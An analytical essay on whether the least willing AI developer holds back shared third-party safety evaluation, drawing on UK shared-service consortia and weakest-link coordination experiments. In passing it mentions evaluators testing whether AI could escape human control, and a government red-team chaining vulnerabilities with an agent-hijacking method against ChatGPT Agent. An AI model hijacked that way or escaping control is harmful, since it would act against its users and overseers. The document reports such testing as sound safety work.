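# Voluntary participation in shared AI evaluation: when the least willing developer sets the pace

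## What developers share when they share evaluation

In third-party AI evaluation, an outside body tests an AI company's models or examines its safety practices. It mainly concerns frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The evaluators are a small group. Some are nonprofits, such as METR, which studies whether AI systems could escape human control, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies. Competing developers often use the same evaluators, but each decides for itself which parts of an arrangement to accept. Whether the developer that accepts least holds back the others is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what they share.

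An evaluator usually starts by putting a set of questions or scenarios to a model, then analyses the responses to learn what the model can do or whether it misbehaves, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, describes four techniques: automated question sets; agent tasks, in which the model gets tools for tasks such as finding a hidden "flag" inside a target computer system; red teaming, in which experts probe the model by hand; and uplift studies, which compare people using the model with people using only existing tools such as internet search.

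An audit is more demanding. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define it as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a stated standard. For frontier AI, they also require deep access to non-public information. They rank such audits on four levels of assurance and consider the upper two infeasible for now. At the top level, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. They judge that the best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and they count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits to reach it.

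### Why rivals would share

The basic case for outside evaluation is that companies should not mark their own work. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) recounts a 2024 workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Her objection is a reason for each developer to have an outside evaluator, but not by itself a reason for rivals to share one.

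The most practical reason for sharing is that qualified evaluators are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, acknowledged in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. More than a year later, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, still describe a small pool of qualified people that overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. There are probably too few first-rate biosecurity testers for five developers to each hire a separate team.

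Sharing evaluation also saves expert labour, because an evaluator that has built a good test can reuse it on the next developer's model. SecureBio, for example, keeps a set of tasks private from all outside parties so that it can reuse them without any developer training on them. Each new model still takes computing time to test, and someone still has to interpret the results. According to the Frontier Model Forum, even repeating a developer's own test may require a near-identical version of the model and full records of the original prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to get.

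A third reason is comparison. If two evaluators test two models in different ways, a reader cannot tell whether different results come from the models or the tests. The Frontier Model Forum concedes this difficulty. Brundage and colleagues add that an evaluator who works with several companies can recognise patterns and carry good practice from one company to another.

The last reason concerns other people's accidents. The Three Mile Island accident set back the whole nuclear industry, safer plants included, and the Chinese milk scandal of 2008 spread distrust across dairy companies for years. Brundage and colleagues draw on both cases to argue that one firm's failure can damage all of its competitors. If they are right, a careful developer has a reason to want its least careful rival evaluated, and not merely itself. They also see the awkward corollary: if only some companies take part,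 the responsible ones bear the cost while the public stays exposed to the industry's "weakest links". (Economists use the related term weakest-link good for a common good whose level equals the smallest contribution. Whether AI safety is such a good is a separate matter.)

Sharing an evaluator also has drawbacks. Evaluators and developers' employees often move in the same professional circles and think about AI risk in similar ways, and Kalkar and colleagues relay a warning that this could produce a "monoculture". A shared evaluator's blind spot then affects every developer that relies on it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that evaluators who work on a company's premises are likely to come across sensitive information by accident, so a developer might reasonably hesitate to admit an evaluator who will visit its competitor next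 month.

### Five things to share

"Working with third parties" can mean sharing an evaluator, money, a test protocol, a published report or a government tester. Opt-in is service by service, so a developer can accept any one of these and refuse the rest.

A common **evaluator** is the form of sharing that already exists on a large scale. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in piloting risk assessments. But using the same evaluator creates no obligation between developers, and each settles its own terms with METR. Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions for evaluators who work inside a company: which systems they may examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what contract governs the work, what they may disclose, and to whom they can escalate a serious concern. A developer can be open on some of these and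 restrictive on others. Its published safety policy will rarely prevent this, because these policies' commitments to outside testing are loosely worded ("as appropriate" at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, "when available and feasible" at OpenAI).

Developers share money for evaluation far less than they share evaluators. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, though developers give it model access and free usage. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover its costs and declines funding in other engagements. A shared fund is still only a proposal. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, starting with the Frontier Model Forum's founding members. Under such a scheme, a developer could decline to contribute, or contribute and still refuse to let anyone test its newest model.

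A **test protocol** is a common method or a common set of minimum conditions. The best-known example is AEF-1, which members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, wrote for themselves. It covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis and disclosure of methods. NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the European Union, has issued best-practice guidance for outside evaluators. But evaluators can adopt a protocol without developers agreeing to it. NPR reports that before the release of OpenAI's Astra model, SecureBio agreed to an evaluation period of five business days and got four, although under AEF-1 an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work and disclosed the shortfall. Without OpenAI's signature, AEF-1 worked as a rule about disclosure and did not lengthen the evaluation.

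Several developers can also appear in one **published report**. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to assess companies one by one and combine the results into a public account of the whole industry, and it has since run a pilot with four of them. A developer can stay out of such a report, or join and supply less information than the others. It may also have a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information before publication. How much that right matters depends on its limits. SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information but does not let them hide poor performance, and it tells readers whether a redaction affects its conclusions.

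A **government tester** differs from a private evaluator chiefly in the national-security expertise it can bring, including knowledge about threats that a nonprofit may never see. OpenAI's agreements with CAISI and the UK institute are nevertheless voluntary. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI describes how CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to build an attack that succeeded about half the time. A developer can withhold such early access or restrict which risks the government examines. Under an agreement between the US institute and the testing company Scale, developers could even have Scale test their models and then, in the words of Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*, "choose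 whether to share the results" with the government.

A full shared evaluation pool would put several developers under common evaluators, funds, rules or reports, with some way of making decisions for the group. Most AI evaluation in late 2026 instead rests on separate contracts with common evaluators. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that evaluators typically worked under bespoke, confidential contracts, and Kalkar and colleagues report in November 2026 that outside evaluations still happen mainly when a company opts in or commissions one. In the newest agreements, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes, OpenAI likewise gives each of four evaluators its own scope.

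### Four senses of pace

To say that one developer sets the pace of evaluation could mean any of four things.

The least willing developer could set the pace by deciding when evaluation starts. Outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR. The UK AI Security Institute roughly estimates that its lightest, automated tier of testing takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. Its deepest tier, with full expert red teaming and sometimes uplift studies, can take several weeks for the tests alone.

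Evaluators also differ in how deep their access goes. Most can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. A few have seen internal documents or the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before it answers. An embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems and employees, gets deeper access still. The right depth is hard to agree on, even where a text calls for access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) observes, leaves open what that means in practice.

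A third sense of shared evaluation is shared scope, meaning which risks the evaluation covers. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. They compared these categories with the policies of seven large developers and judged that the policies fully covered only information security. They also found that evaluators mostly examine models and rarely the organisations that build them, so a company could pass every test of its model without anyone examining how it makes decisions.

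Finally, openness is how much the public learns. Charnock and colleagues list four levels: no information, only a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report.

A developer might let evaluators read almost everything but publish almost nothing. Limits on one aspect of an evaluation can also restrict another, as when SecureBio had too little time and so covered less. There need not be a single least willing developer, because the one that starts latest may also publish the most. A claim that "the laggard decides" can therefore be checked only if it specifies which service and what sense of pace it means.

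The pace of evaluation is also separate from the pace of AI development, meaning how fast companies build and release more capable models. Evaluators could start earlier and test more thoroughly without delaying a release, and a company could postpone a model for reasons unrelated to evaluation. But the two are linked when the release date is fixed and the model is late, because the developer then cuts testing short. A developer that slows evaluation is not slowing AI development, and may well be speeding it up.

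### The hypothesis

The question is under which opt-in and decision rules the least willing member would fix the result for everyone. A little notation helps. Take one service and one sense of pace, say the number of business days that each developer gives a common evaluator before release. Let *x*ᵢ be the most that developer *i* would accept, and *y*ᵢ the number of days that the evaluation of its model actually gets. The least willing member is the one with the smallest *x*. It sets the pace if

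*y*ᵢ = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) for every developer *i*,

including all those that would have accepted more.

Suppose three developers would accept at most 20, 10 and 4 days. Under separate contracts, each gets its own maximum, *y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ, and the third developer doesn't limit the others. If all three must have identical terms and each can veto them, they end up with 4 days. A majority vote on identical terms would probably give 10, provided the third developer cannot leave. If it can, the other two may keep their 10 days while the third makes its own arrangements or none.

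So the hypothesis holds only if the members get a single common result, such as one start date or one set of terms, and the others cannot go ahead without the reluctant member's consent. Opt-in participation alone guarantees neither condition. The outcome depends on the aggregation rule, which is how individual choices combine into what the group gets, and opt-in is compatible with several such rules.

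Two weaker versions of the claim could hold even under separate contracts. First, an evaluator that wants to rank all three models on the same tests under the same conditions can use only tests that fit into 4 days, even if it has 20 days for one of the models. The least willing developer then limits the comparison but not the individual evaluations. Second, a developer that would have accepted 20 days might see a rival release after 4 and lower its own offer. The *x*s themselves would then change, though no rule requires it. Evidence for this second version would have to show a willing developer lowering its offer because a competitor had declined.

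Much of the apparent evidence that the least willing developer sets the pace may have other explanations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. If so, evaluation could be thin across the industry because every developer prefers it that way, without any one of them holding the others back. A developer may also offer little because it lacks the staff to support evaluators rather than because it is reluctant. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that in three joint testing exercises by government institutes, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while Kenya's institute contributed test data and, later, tasks, with no documented role in running the models. This suggests that whoever controls the infrastructure may shape a shared evaluation more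 than its most reluctant participant does.

A case would therefore support the hypothesis only if a developer had agreed to more evaluation but received less because another developer refused.

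## How opt-in slows shared-service consortia

Public bodies have been sharing services for much longer than AI developers have been sharing evaluators. Councils buy supplies together, hospitals and universities pool purchasing and IT, and government departments use common payroll and accounting systems. In a shared-service consortium, members get an internal service from a common provider instead of each running its own. British auditors have followed some of these consortia for years, so we can often see who held back and what the others lost as a result.

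Shared arrangements can be very loose. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Structures for Collaboration and Shared Services* (2006), a guide for English councils, covers arrangements ranging from agreeing a common strategy to running a joint service. One of its examples is the Yorkshire Purchasing Organisation, through which 12 councils supplied goods to educational institutions. A court allowed the organisation to buy stock before it had any firm orders, so a school that ordered nothing would hardly have affected the others.

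Members of a shared payroll system depend on each other more. The National Audit Office's *Shared service centres* (2016) explains that the savings come from running one standard process in high volumes and from using a specialist provider. Companies and councils typically claim to save over 20% of annual running costs, but each member must give up some of its own ways of working. The savings therefore depend on how many members join and whether they accept the same process, and under service-by-service opt-in each member makes both choices for itself.

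The National Audit Office's *Update on government shared services* (2026) describes how four professional groups that work across UK government (finance, HR, grants and procurement) began merging their standards into a single reference model, NOVA, in 2023. Finance and grants took part fully. HR helped with the design but did not work towards using its new standard, and procurement opted out of all but one process. The finance teams were still able to make progress, and most of the government's shared-service groups found them the easiest to prepare. But the gaps make it harder to combine data across government, much as a four-day evaluation of one AI model limits what an evaluator can compare across three models.

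A reluctant member can delay the others by leaving them with a larger bill, not agreeing to a common design, not being ready for a joint launch, or demanding changes as a condition of staying.

### Fixed costs spread over fewer members

Suppose a service costs 100 no matter how many members use it and is worth 45, 40, 30, 20 and 10 to its five members. They split the cost equally, and any of them may leave.

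| Members left | Equal share of the cost | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | the member that values the service at 10 |
| 4 | 25 | the member that values it at 20 |
| 3 | 33.3 | the member that values it at 30 |
| 2 | 50 | both remaining members, at 45 and 40 |

The service collapses although it was worth 145 in total and cost only 100. (Shares in proportion to value would have kept everyone in, with each member paying about 69% of what the service is worth to it.)

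The member with the least to gain starts this collapse but does not cause it alone. If the fourth member valued the service at 30 rather than 20, all four remaining members would still gain after the first departure raised their shares to 25. The service would survive, with each member paying 5 more than before. The effect of one reluctant member therefore depends on how close the others are to leaving.

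The UK government's shared service centres looked vulnerable to this kind of unravelling. In 2013 the Cabinet Office, the ministry that coordinates government, outsourced back-office work to two centres. The company arvato took over the Department for Transport's existing centre, and SSCL, a joint venture between Steria and the Cabinet Office, ran the other. The government chose not to force departments to join. The departments' business cases estimated a ten-year net benefit of £71 million for Transport and £1 million for the culture department, and a net loss of £1 million for the Treasury.

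Four other public bodies planned to use arvato's centre, but all withdrew without moving any services to it. On the National Audit Office's figures, they would have brought 6,000 of the centre's planned 23,700 users. If arvato's costs had all been fixed, the cost per remaining user would have been about a third higher than planned. The true increase was presumably smaller, because some costs fall when there are fewer users.

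The departures did not follow the order in the worked example, though. The communities department expected to gain £20 million and left as well. The Civil Nuclear Constabulary, a police force, left because it was unsure it could move by April 2016 and considered that an unacceptable operational risk. In this case the delay caused the departure, rather than the other way round. Transport kept its existing finance and HR services from arvato, with an immediate 25% cut in costs.

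The government's current programme dates from 2021 and groups departments into five clusters, each with its own system. Seven departments are assigned to a cluster named Matrix. Two of them, the Treasury and the Department for Education, already have modern systems and have not committed to joining. In October 2025, Matrix estimated that without them its net benefit would fall by 41%, from £185 million to £109 million. The Treasury disputes these figures. Even if they are right, Matrix would still be worth running, and it plans to fill the gap with smaller public bodies.

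A shared recruitment system came closer to collapse. The government was building a central platform for job applications across the civil service, and the Overseas and Unity clusters left recruitment out of their own systems because they expected to use it. Between 2023 and 2025, some clusters said they would rather use the recruitment software in the systems they were buying anyway. In October 2025 the Cabinet Office cut the project back to services such as a central jobs board and agreed that each cluster would handle applications itself. Overseas now has neither the software nor the money to develop it. The Cabinet Office estimates the cost of the change at £26 million to £38 million.

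This nearly passes the test for the hypothesis, since Overseas had agreed to share a service and lost it after others preferred not to. However, the National Audit Office also criticises the Cabinet Office for not reassessing the project as soon as it could have, so the clusters' reluctance may not have been enough to make the project fail.

### A common design that needs everyone's consent

The clearest case of some members holding up another comes from arvato's centre. While arvato was building a new standard system, every customer had to agree to changes in its design, including departments that had not yet moved any work to the centre. Even a change to the number of fields for storing an item of data had to wait for the Treasury, the culture department and the communities department. The National Audit Office found that the delays fell mostly on Transport, since those three were not using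 the centre.

As the hypothesis requires, the result was the same for every department and nothing could proceed without their consent. But the departments that kept Transport waiting may not have objected. The Treasury expected to lose slightly by joining and the culture department expected to gain almost nothing, so neither had much reason to reply quickly. Under a unanimity rule, this kind of indifference can delay a project as much as a refusal.

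It is hard to tell how much of Transport's delay came from the consent rule. arvato first planned to have Transport and its agencies on the new system by the end of 2014, but by January 2016 it was proposing the end of 2017. After the other departments left, the parties agreed in principle that most of Transport's agencies would use an upgraded version of different software, and that only the Maritime and Coastguard Agency would stay on the system arvato had built. If the other departments' vetoes had been the main obstacle, the original project would probably have recovered once those departments left.

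A consortium can replace unanimity with a design authority, a body that decides which changes to accept. arvato's customers had none at the start. SSCL's customers had one, but the National Audit Office judged that it had not worked well, based on their complaints and the volume of changes.

Two of the current clusters took opposite approaches to design. In Synergy, led by the Department for Work and Pensions, all four departments settled the key decisions on HR, finance and procurement at the same time. Unity, under the tax authority, runs four separate projects with their own timelines. As of November 2025, Unity's three departments expected to finish joining between April and July 2027, and Synergy's four between August 2027 and August 2028. Synergy's later dates are what one would expect if common decisions are slow, but they could also reflect its size, since it has two and a half times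 as many users.

### A launch that waits for the last member

If five members must all start on the same day, and each has an independent 80% chance of being ready, the chance that all of them are ready is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

If a joint launch needs all five members and each is independently 80% likely to be ready on time, four will be ready on average, but the chance of launching on time is only 33%. Raising that chance to 80% would require each member to be about 96% likely to be ready. With ten members at 80% each, the chance falls to 11%.

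Even if all five members are eager, the launch will probably be late, so a late launch is poor evidence that somebody was holding back. This assumes that each member's 80% chance of being ready on time is independent of the others'. If all five are waiting for the same supplier, and are ready or late together, the chance of an on-time launch is 80% and the supplier effectively sets the date. If members can start separately, each has an 80% chance of starting on time, whatever the others do.

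The two British centres let many of their customers start separately but still ran late. The Environment Agency moved to SSCL's system in September 2015 without waiting for the other customers. By spring 2016, only 2 of 26 organisations had moved to a standard system, and none had met its target date. The two that moved were nine months late on average, and the nine without an agreed plan were already 19 months behind. Some organisations planned to move in groups, where one unprepared member can hold up the rest. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, was to move with the Cabinet Office and the Department for Education.

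SSCL's customers also had little reason to hurry. They had promised to keep to the timetable only if they were satisfied with the new system. They could put off the move for as long as their old systems worked, and SSCL paid to keep those running. The National Audit Office warned that a department that delayed might reduce its own risk but disrupt the timing of other departments' moves.

One late component can hold up the rest of a project even when a cluster has only one member. The Ministry of Defence has a cluster to itself, so no other department had to agree to anything. Its HR system for military staff will still probably be at least a year late, and this affects the whole programme because finance and other functions need the HR data.

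Matrix planned to start with the Cabinet Office and the culture department in July 2026 and to let its reluctant members, the Treasury and Education, decide afterwards. Computer Weekly's *PAC worried shared services strategy set to fail* reports that this first launch has slipped to December 2026 without explanation. The Treasury also intends to announce its decision in December. The plan never required the Treasury to decide before the first launch, so its indecision does not readily explain the delay.

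### Customisation to keep a reluctant member

A consortium can also persuade a reluctant member to stay by adapting the service to it. British government has long done this. The National Audit Office's *Efficiency and reform in government corporate functions through shared service centres* (2012) found that complex services, too closely tailored to individual departments, had raised costs and reduced flexibility. Amyas Morse, then head of the audit office, warned in its *Update on the Next Generation Shared Services Strategy* (2014) that the new centres could face the same difficulty, because there was a tension between getting departments to join, keeping to the timetable and maintaining one standard model that all of them would accept.

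Each department was meant to have a system that was 80% standard and 20% its own, but nobody defined the split any further. By March 2016 SSCL had 502 unfinished change requests from its customers, including 259 from the Ministry of Justice and 66 from the Home Office. Some requests were for new services or business support, but a backlog of that size suggests that the customers had not really settled on a common system.

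These two departments were large, with 70,000 and 26,000 users, and neither had the least to gain from joining. They had signed up soon after SSCL's centre opened without comparing their own processes with SSCL's in any detail, so they got services that did not match their requirements and asked for changes. The member that shapes a shared service can therefore be the biggest or the least prepared rather than the least willing. An AI developer with unusual security rules might similarly shape a common test protocol, even if it was keen to take part.

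If a consortium refuses to customise its software for a member, it may have to proceed without that member. The Attorney General's Office gets its HR and finance services from the Government Legal Department, whose specialised work would have required major changes to Matrix's software. Matrix left the office out of its October 2025 business case, so the office had no say over the timetable for the remaining departments.

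### Where opt-in did not hold others back

The Overseas cluster is an example of voluntary sharing that did not stall. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and six smaller bodies from its group had its system in regular use by December 2023. The overseas staff of three other departments had joined by April 2024, and further departments are to negotiate their entry by 2027. Departments pay fees to use the system, so one that stays out may deprive the Foreign Office of some income, but it cannot delay a system that is already running. The cluster did suffer when the common recruitment platform fell through, because it had left that part to others.

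A central cybersecurity service has also worked well without compulsion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit*, Breandán Knowlton-Hung, a senior security official in the UK Civil Service, describes a service that scans thousands of public bodies for weaknesses and alerts whoever is responsible. He reports that the median time to fix one class of weakness fell from about 50 days to eight, although nobody had ordered the fixes. This is an official's account of his own programme, not an audit, and the public bodies are not a consortium sharing costs. But it illustrates how opt-in can be harmless when organisations can repair their own systems without waiting for one another.

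Cooperatives can choose a structure that lets only some members take part. *The Business Of Shared Services*, from the Rural Wisconsin Health Cooperative in the United States, lists several. Some or all members can set up a joint venture, one member can own a service that the others use, or the cooperative can negotiate a master contract that each member then signs separately with the vendor. A hospital that declines to sign a master contract does not stop its neighbours from signing, though the vendor might offer them worse terms if it expects little business. The source reports no results for these options, so it does not show that opt-in worked in Wisconsin.

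### Poor contracts, failed IT and weak leadership

Most of the delays at the two British centres have plausible causes other than opt-in, and these would have delayed a consortium of willing members too. arvato kept allowing six weeks for user testing although earlier attempts had taken several months, and it had trouble extracting data from systems it managed itself. SSCL struggled to produce sufficiently detailed plans. The Cabinet Office added the design of a standard system to SSCL's contract only after it had narrowed the field to three bidders. Both suppliers had to bring in subcontractors to build their systems. By 2016, five senior officials had held overall responsibility for the programme.

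The National Audit Office acknowledged that it could not always identify the exact cause of a problem. Where both the government and a supplier had contributed, it concentrated on the government's part to draw lessons. That is reasonable for an auditor, but it probably makes the departments' behaviour look more important than it was. The contracts also discouraged customers and suppliers from admitting that they would miss a date, because whoever did so risked taking the blame and having to pay. The official timetable may therefore not show who fell behind first.

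A comparison of savings does favour the opt-in explanation. By 2016 departments had saved £86 million through lower charges for outsourced work, which required no common design because the centres largely kept the old systems. They reported only £4 million in savings from transforming the services, which depended on moving everyone to standard systems. This gap is consistent with common decisions causing the trouble, but building new IT is also much harder than keeping old IT running, and the Cabinet Office admitted that it was not tracking all the benefits of transformation.

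Southwest One, a British joint venture, also ended badly, but its contract looks like a stronger explanation than opt-in. Somerset County Council, a borough council and the local police authority set it up in 2007, with IBM as majority owner, to provide IT, finance and HR services. The MJ, a local government magazine, reported that more than 30 other public organisations would be able to buy services through it. The European Services Strategy Unit's *Southwest One* (2008), a union-funded critique, noted that they could skip the usual procurement process. Joining was optional for these organisations, and the founding members did not have to wait for them.

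The venture still shrank. *3 Lessons from Somerset Council’s Final Southwest One Termination*, by the consultancy Best Practice Group, reports that a renegotiation in 2012 cut the contract from £535 million to £158 million, and that the council paid £5.9 million the next year to settle a dispute. Press reports at the outset had valued the deal at £400 million, so the size of the cut is uncertain. Local Government Lawyer's *Report into Southwest One pinpoints “incredibly complicated” contract* describes a report to the council's audit committee that listed avoiding overly complicated contracts as one of the main lessons.

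The council's own review, quoted in the Best Practice Group's *Southwest One reveals 6 further lessons learned from its Shared Services partnership*, mentions that the members had competing priorities and differing opinions of the venture's performance. But partners can disagree about how well a service is working without stopping each other from getting more of it.

The Public Accounts Committee, Britain's parliamentary spending watchdog, comes close to saying that the least willing member sets the pace. In *Government shared services* (2026), it objected to letting departments decide case by case whether to join, because this made the strategy "optional and therefore potentially unworkable". It also criticised the Treasury for funding the strategy and expecting others to join while remaining unconvinced itself. The committee worries partly that other departments will follow the Treasury's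 example, which is the weaker version of the hypothesis, in which a willing member lowers its own offer. There is little sign of this so far in Matrix, where the other five departments all had firm commitments in November 2025. The claim that a voluntary scheme may be unworkable is also broader than the claim that its least willing member sets the pace, which is an inference from the cases, best supported by arvato's consent rule and the recruitment platform.

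Weak leadership is harder to separate from the hypothesis than bad software is. The Cabinet Office oversaw the contracts with arvato and SSCL, but it had no authority over departments' budgets and no mandate to act on their behalf. It tried to build consensus among them, which was slow and generally failed. According to Computer Weekly, the Cabinet Office now insists that departments must join a cluster, while the Treasury claims the right to decide for itself. If the Cabinet Office could have overruled departments, it could also have ended the wait for three of them to approve arvato's data fields, so weak leadership and the least willing member's veto were the same problem in that case.

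Authority over departments would still not have given them the staff to act. Before the cybersecurity service changed its approach, it relied on central standards that many public bodies failed to meet, and one in three government cyber posts was vacant or filled by a temporary contractor. Knowlton-Hung told Infosecurity Magazine that people "didn't refuse to act. They just couldn't". When a department doesn't move its payroll, it is difficult for outsiders to tell whether it lacks the staff or is unwilling.

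## Models of when the least willing member decides

Weak contracts, late software and reluctant departments all delayed the British consortia at the same time, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Economists and political scientists have studied simpler versions of the problem using models with hypothetical players and known payoffs, and have run some of these as laboratory experiments with paid volunteers. Their results suggest that one reluctant member can hold a group back, but also that a group can achieve very little even when no member is reluctant.

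### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a common good is the simple sum of what people contribute to it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives. If *x*ᵢ is what member *i* contributes and *X* is the amount that everyone gets, the three aggregation rules are:

- Sum: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- Minimum, or "weakest link": *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)
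- Maximum, or "best shot": *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

In the earlier example, the three developers test for 20, 10 and 4 days, so the sum is 34, the minimum is 4 and the maximum is 20. The third developer sets the result only under the minimum rule. Its reluctance lowers the total under the sum rule and makes no difference under the maximum rule.

According to Hirshleifer, the minimum rule tends to arise when each member in effect has a veto over the total, as when each looks after one link of a chain. The maximum rule tends to arise when there is one overwhelmingly important prize and anybody's effort might win it. Shared AI evaluation includes examples of all three:

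| What developers share | Common result | Closest rule | Effect of one developer that offers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fund for evaluators | Money available | Sum | The fund is smaller |
| A common evaluator with separate contracts | Test methods that the evaluator can reuse | Maximum | Little, if another developer gives good access |
| A test protocol with identical terms | The terms | Minimum, if each developer has a veto | No protocol |
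| A report that ranks every developer | Tests that every model has undergone | Minimum | No complete ranking |
| A government tester | Knowledge of a flaw that several models have | Maximum | Little, if the tester finds the flaw elsewhere |

These models fit shared AI evaluation only approximately. When a report describes each developer separately, its value is closer to the sum of its chapters' values, because each chapter is useful without the others.

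Some cases fall between the sum and the minimum. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* includes a formula that weights contributions in order from smallest to largest. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, our three developers would produce 4 + 5 + 5 = 14. An extra day from the least willing developer would add a full day to the result, while an extra day from the most willing would add only a quarter of a day. Public safety may well work like this. One developer's untested model remains dangerous however carefully the others test theirs, but the others' testing still makes their own models safer.

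The correction also explains why a willing member would hold back under the minimum rule. Suppose developer A wants at most 4 days of testing even if B matches it, and B wants at most 20. B is free to do more than 4 days but will stop there, because further testing by B alone would add nothing to the common result. The best level for the two together is probably between 4 and 20 days, but A would be worse off at that level unless B compensated it.

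Hirshleifer argued that the minimum rule discourages free-riding, meaning benefiting from a common good while leaving others to provide it. Under the minimum rule, a member that cuts its contribution below the others' also cuts what it receives. Under the sum rule, it still benefits from everyone else's contributions, and under the maximum rule, all but one member can stop contributing. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the three rules in experiments where players chose in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed these predictions.

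### The minimum-effort game

Hirshleifer expected A and B to settle at 4 days, the highest level that both of them want. But 2 days would also be stable, since neither gains by offering 3 while the other offers 2. Whether people reach the best of the stable levels is a question for experiments, and van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, devised the standard one. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others and earns, in dollars,

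0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

If everyone chooses 7, each player earns 0.60 + 1.40 − 0.70 = $1.30. If everyone chooses 1, each earns 0.60 + 0.20 − 0.10 = $0.70. A player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 earns 0.60 + 0.20 − 0.70 = $0.10.

All the players have the same payoffs, so there is no least willing member, and all do best when everyone chooses 7. A player who drops to 6 while the others stay at 7 saves 10 cents of effort but loses 20 cents of reward, so nobody gains by cheating. The only reason to choose a low number is the fear that somebody else will.

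Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes large groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University who learned only the group's lowest effort after each round. Their first choices varied widely, but by the tenth round 72% of the students chose 1, the lowest effort available.

The students seem to have understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% chose 7 immediately and 96% did so by the fifth round. When effort cost 10 cents again, effort fell faster than before, and within five rounds 84% of players were choosing the lowest level.

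Pairs did much better, as long as they stayed together. In fixed pairs, 90% of players reached 7 within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairs every round, efforts showed no clear trend. A small group evidently helps, and so does meeting the same partner again, because a player can then choose a high number in the hope that the partner will choose a higher one next time.

The larger the group, the more confident a player must be in each of the others. Suppose each of the other players will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 pays at least as well as choosing 1 only if there is at least a 50% chance that all of them choose 7. In a pair, a player therefore needs to be at least 50% confident that the other will choose 7. In a group of five, the player needs to be about 84% confident in each of the other four, and in a group of 15, about 95% confident in each of the other 14.

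Results were very different in a second set of experiments, where payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum, so one timid player could no longer hold down everyone's payoff. Crawford reports that these groups almost always converged on their first-round median. A shared evaluation pool that went by the median developer might likewise stay near its opening terms, whether good or bad. The comparison is imperfect, though, because most of the median groups had nine players, and the payoffs penalised players for being far from the median in either direction.

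Unlike these students, developers can talk to one another and sign contracts. A developer that gives evaluators 20 days while its rivals give 4 also learns something about its own model from the extra days. If that knowledge is worth more than the testing costs, the developer resembles the students whose effort was free and has no reason to cut back to 4 days. The minimum-effort game better fits a joint ranking or a common protocol, where one developer's extra work may be useless without the others'.

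### Paying a group to start again

If fear of the others keeps a group at the bottom, a higher reward for success might get it out. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tested this on groups of four "employees" at an imaginary firm. Each chose 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours of effort and earned, in experimental pesetas,

200 − 5 × (own effort) + *B* × (lowest effort in the firm),

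where *B* was a bonus rate that the experimenters controlled. For the first ten rounds *B* was 6. An employee who went from 0 to 10 hours lost 50 pesetas if anyone stayed at 0 and gained only 10 if everyone followed. That is a poor bet unless the employee is about 94% confident in each colleague. By the tenth round, 45 of the 58 firms had a lowest effort of zero.

The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in most of the firms. Of the 38 failing firms that got an increase, 15 had all four employees at 40 hours ten rounds later, and 11 still had at least one employee at zero hours. Firms whose bonus stayed at 6 did not improve.

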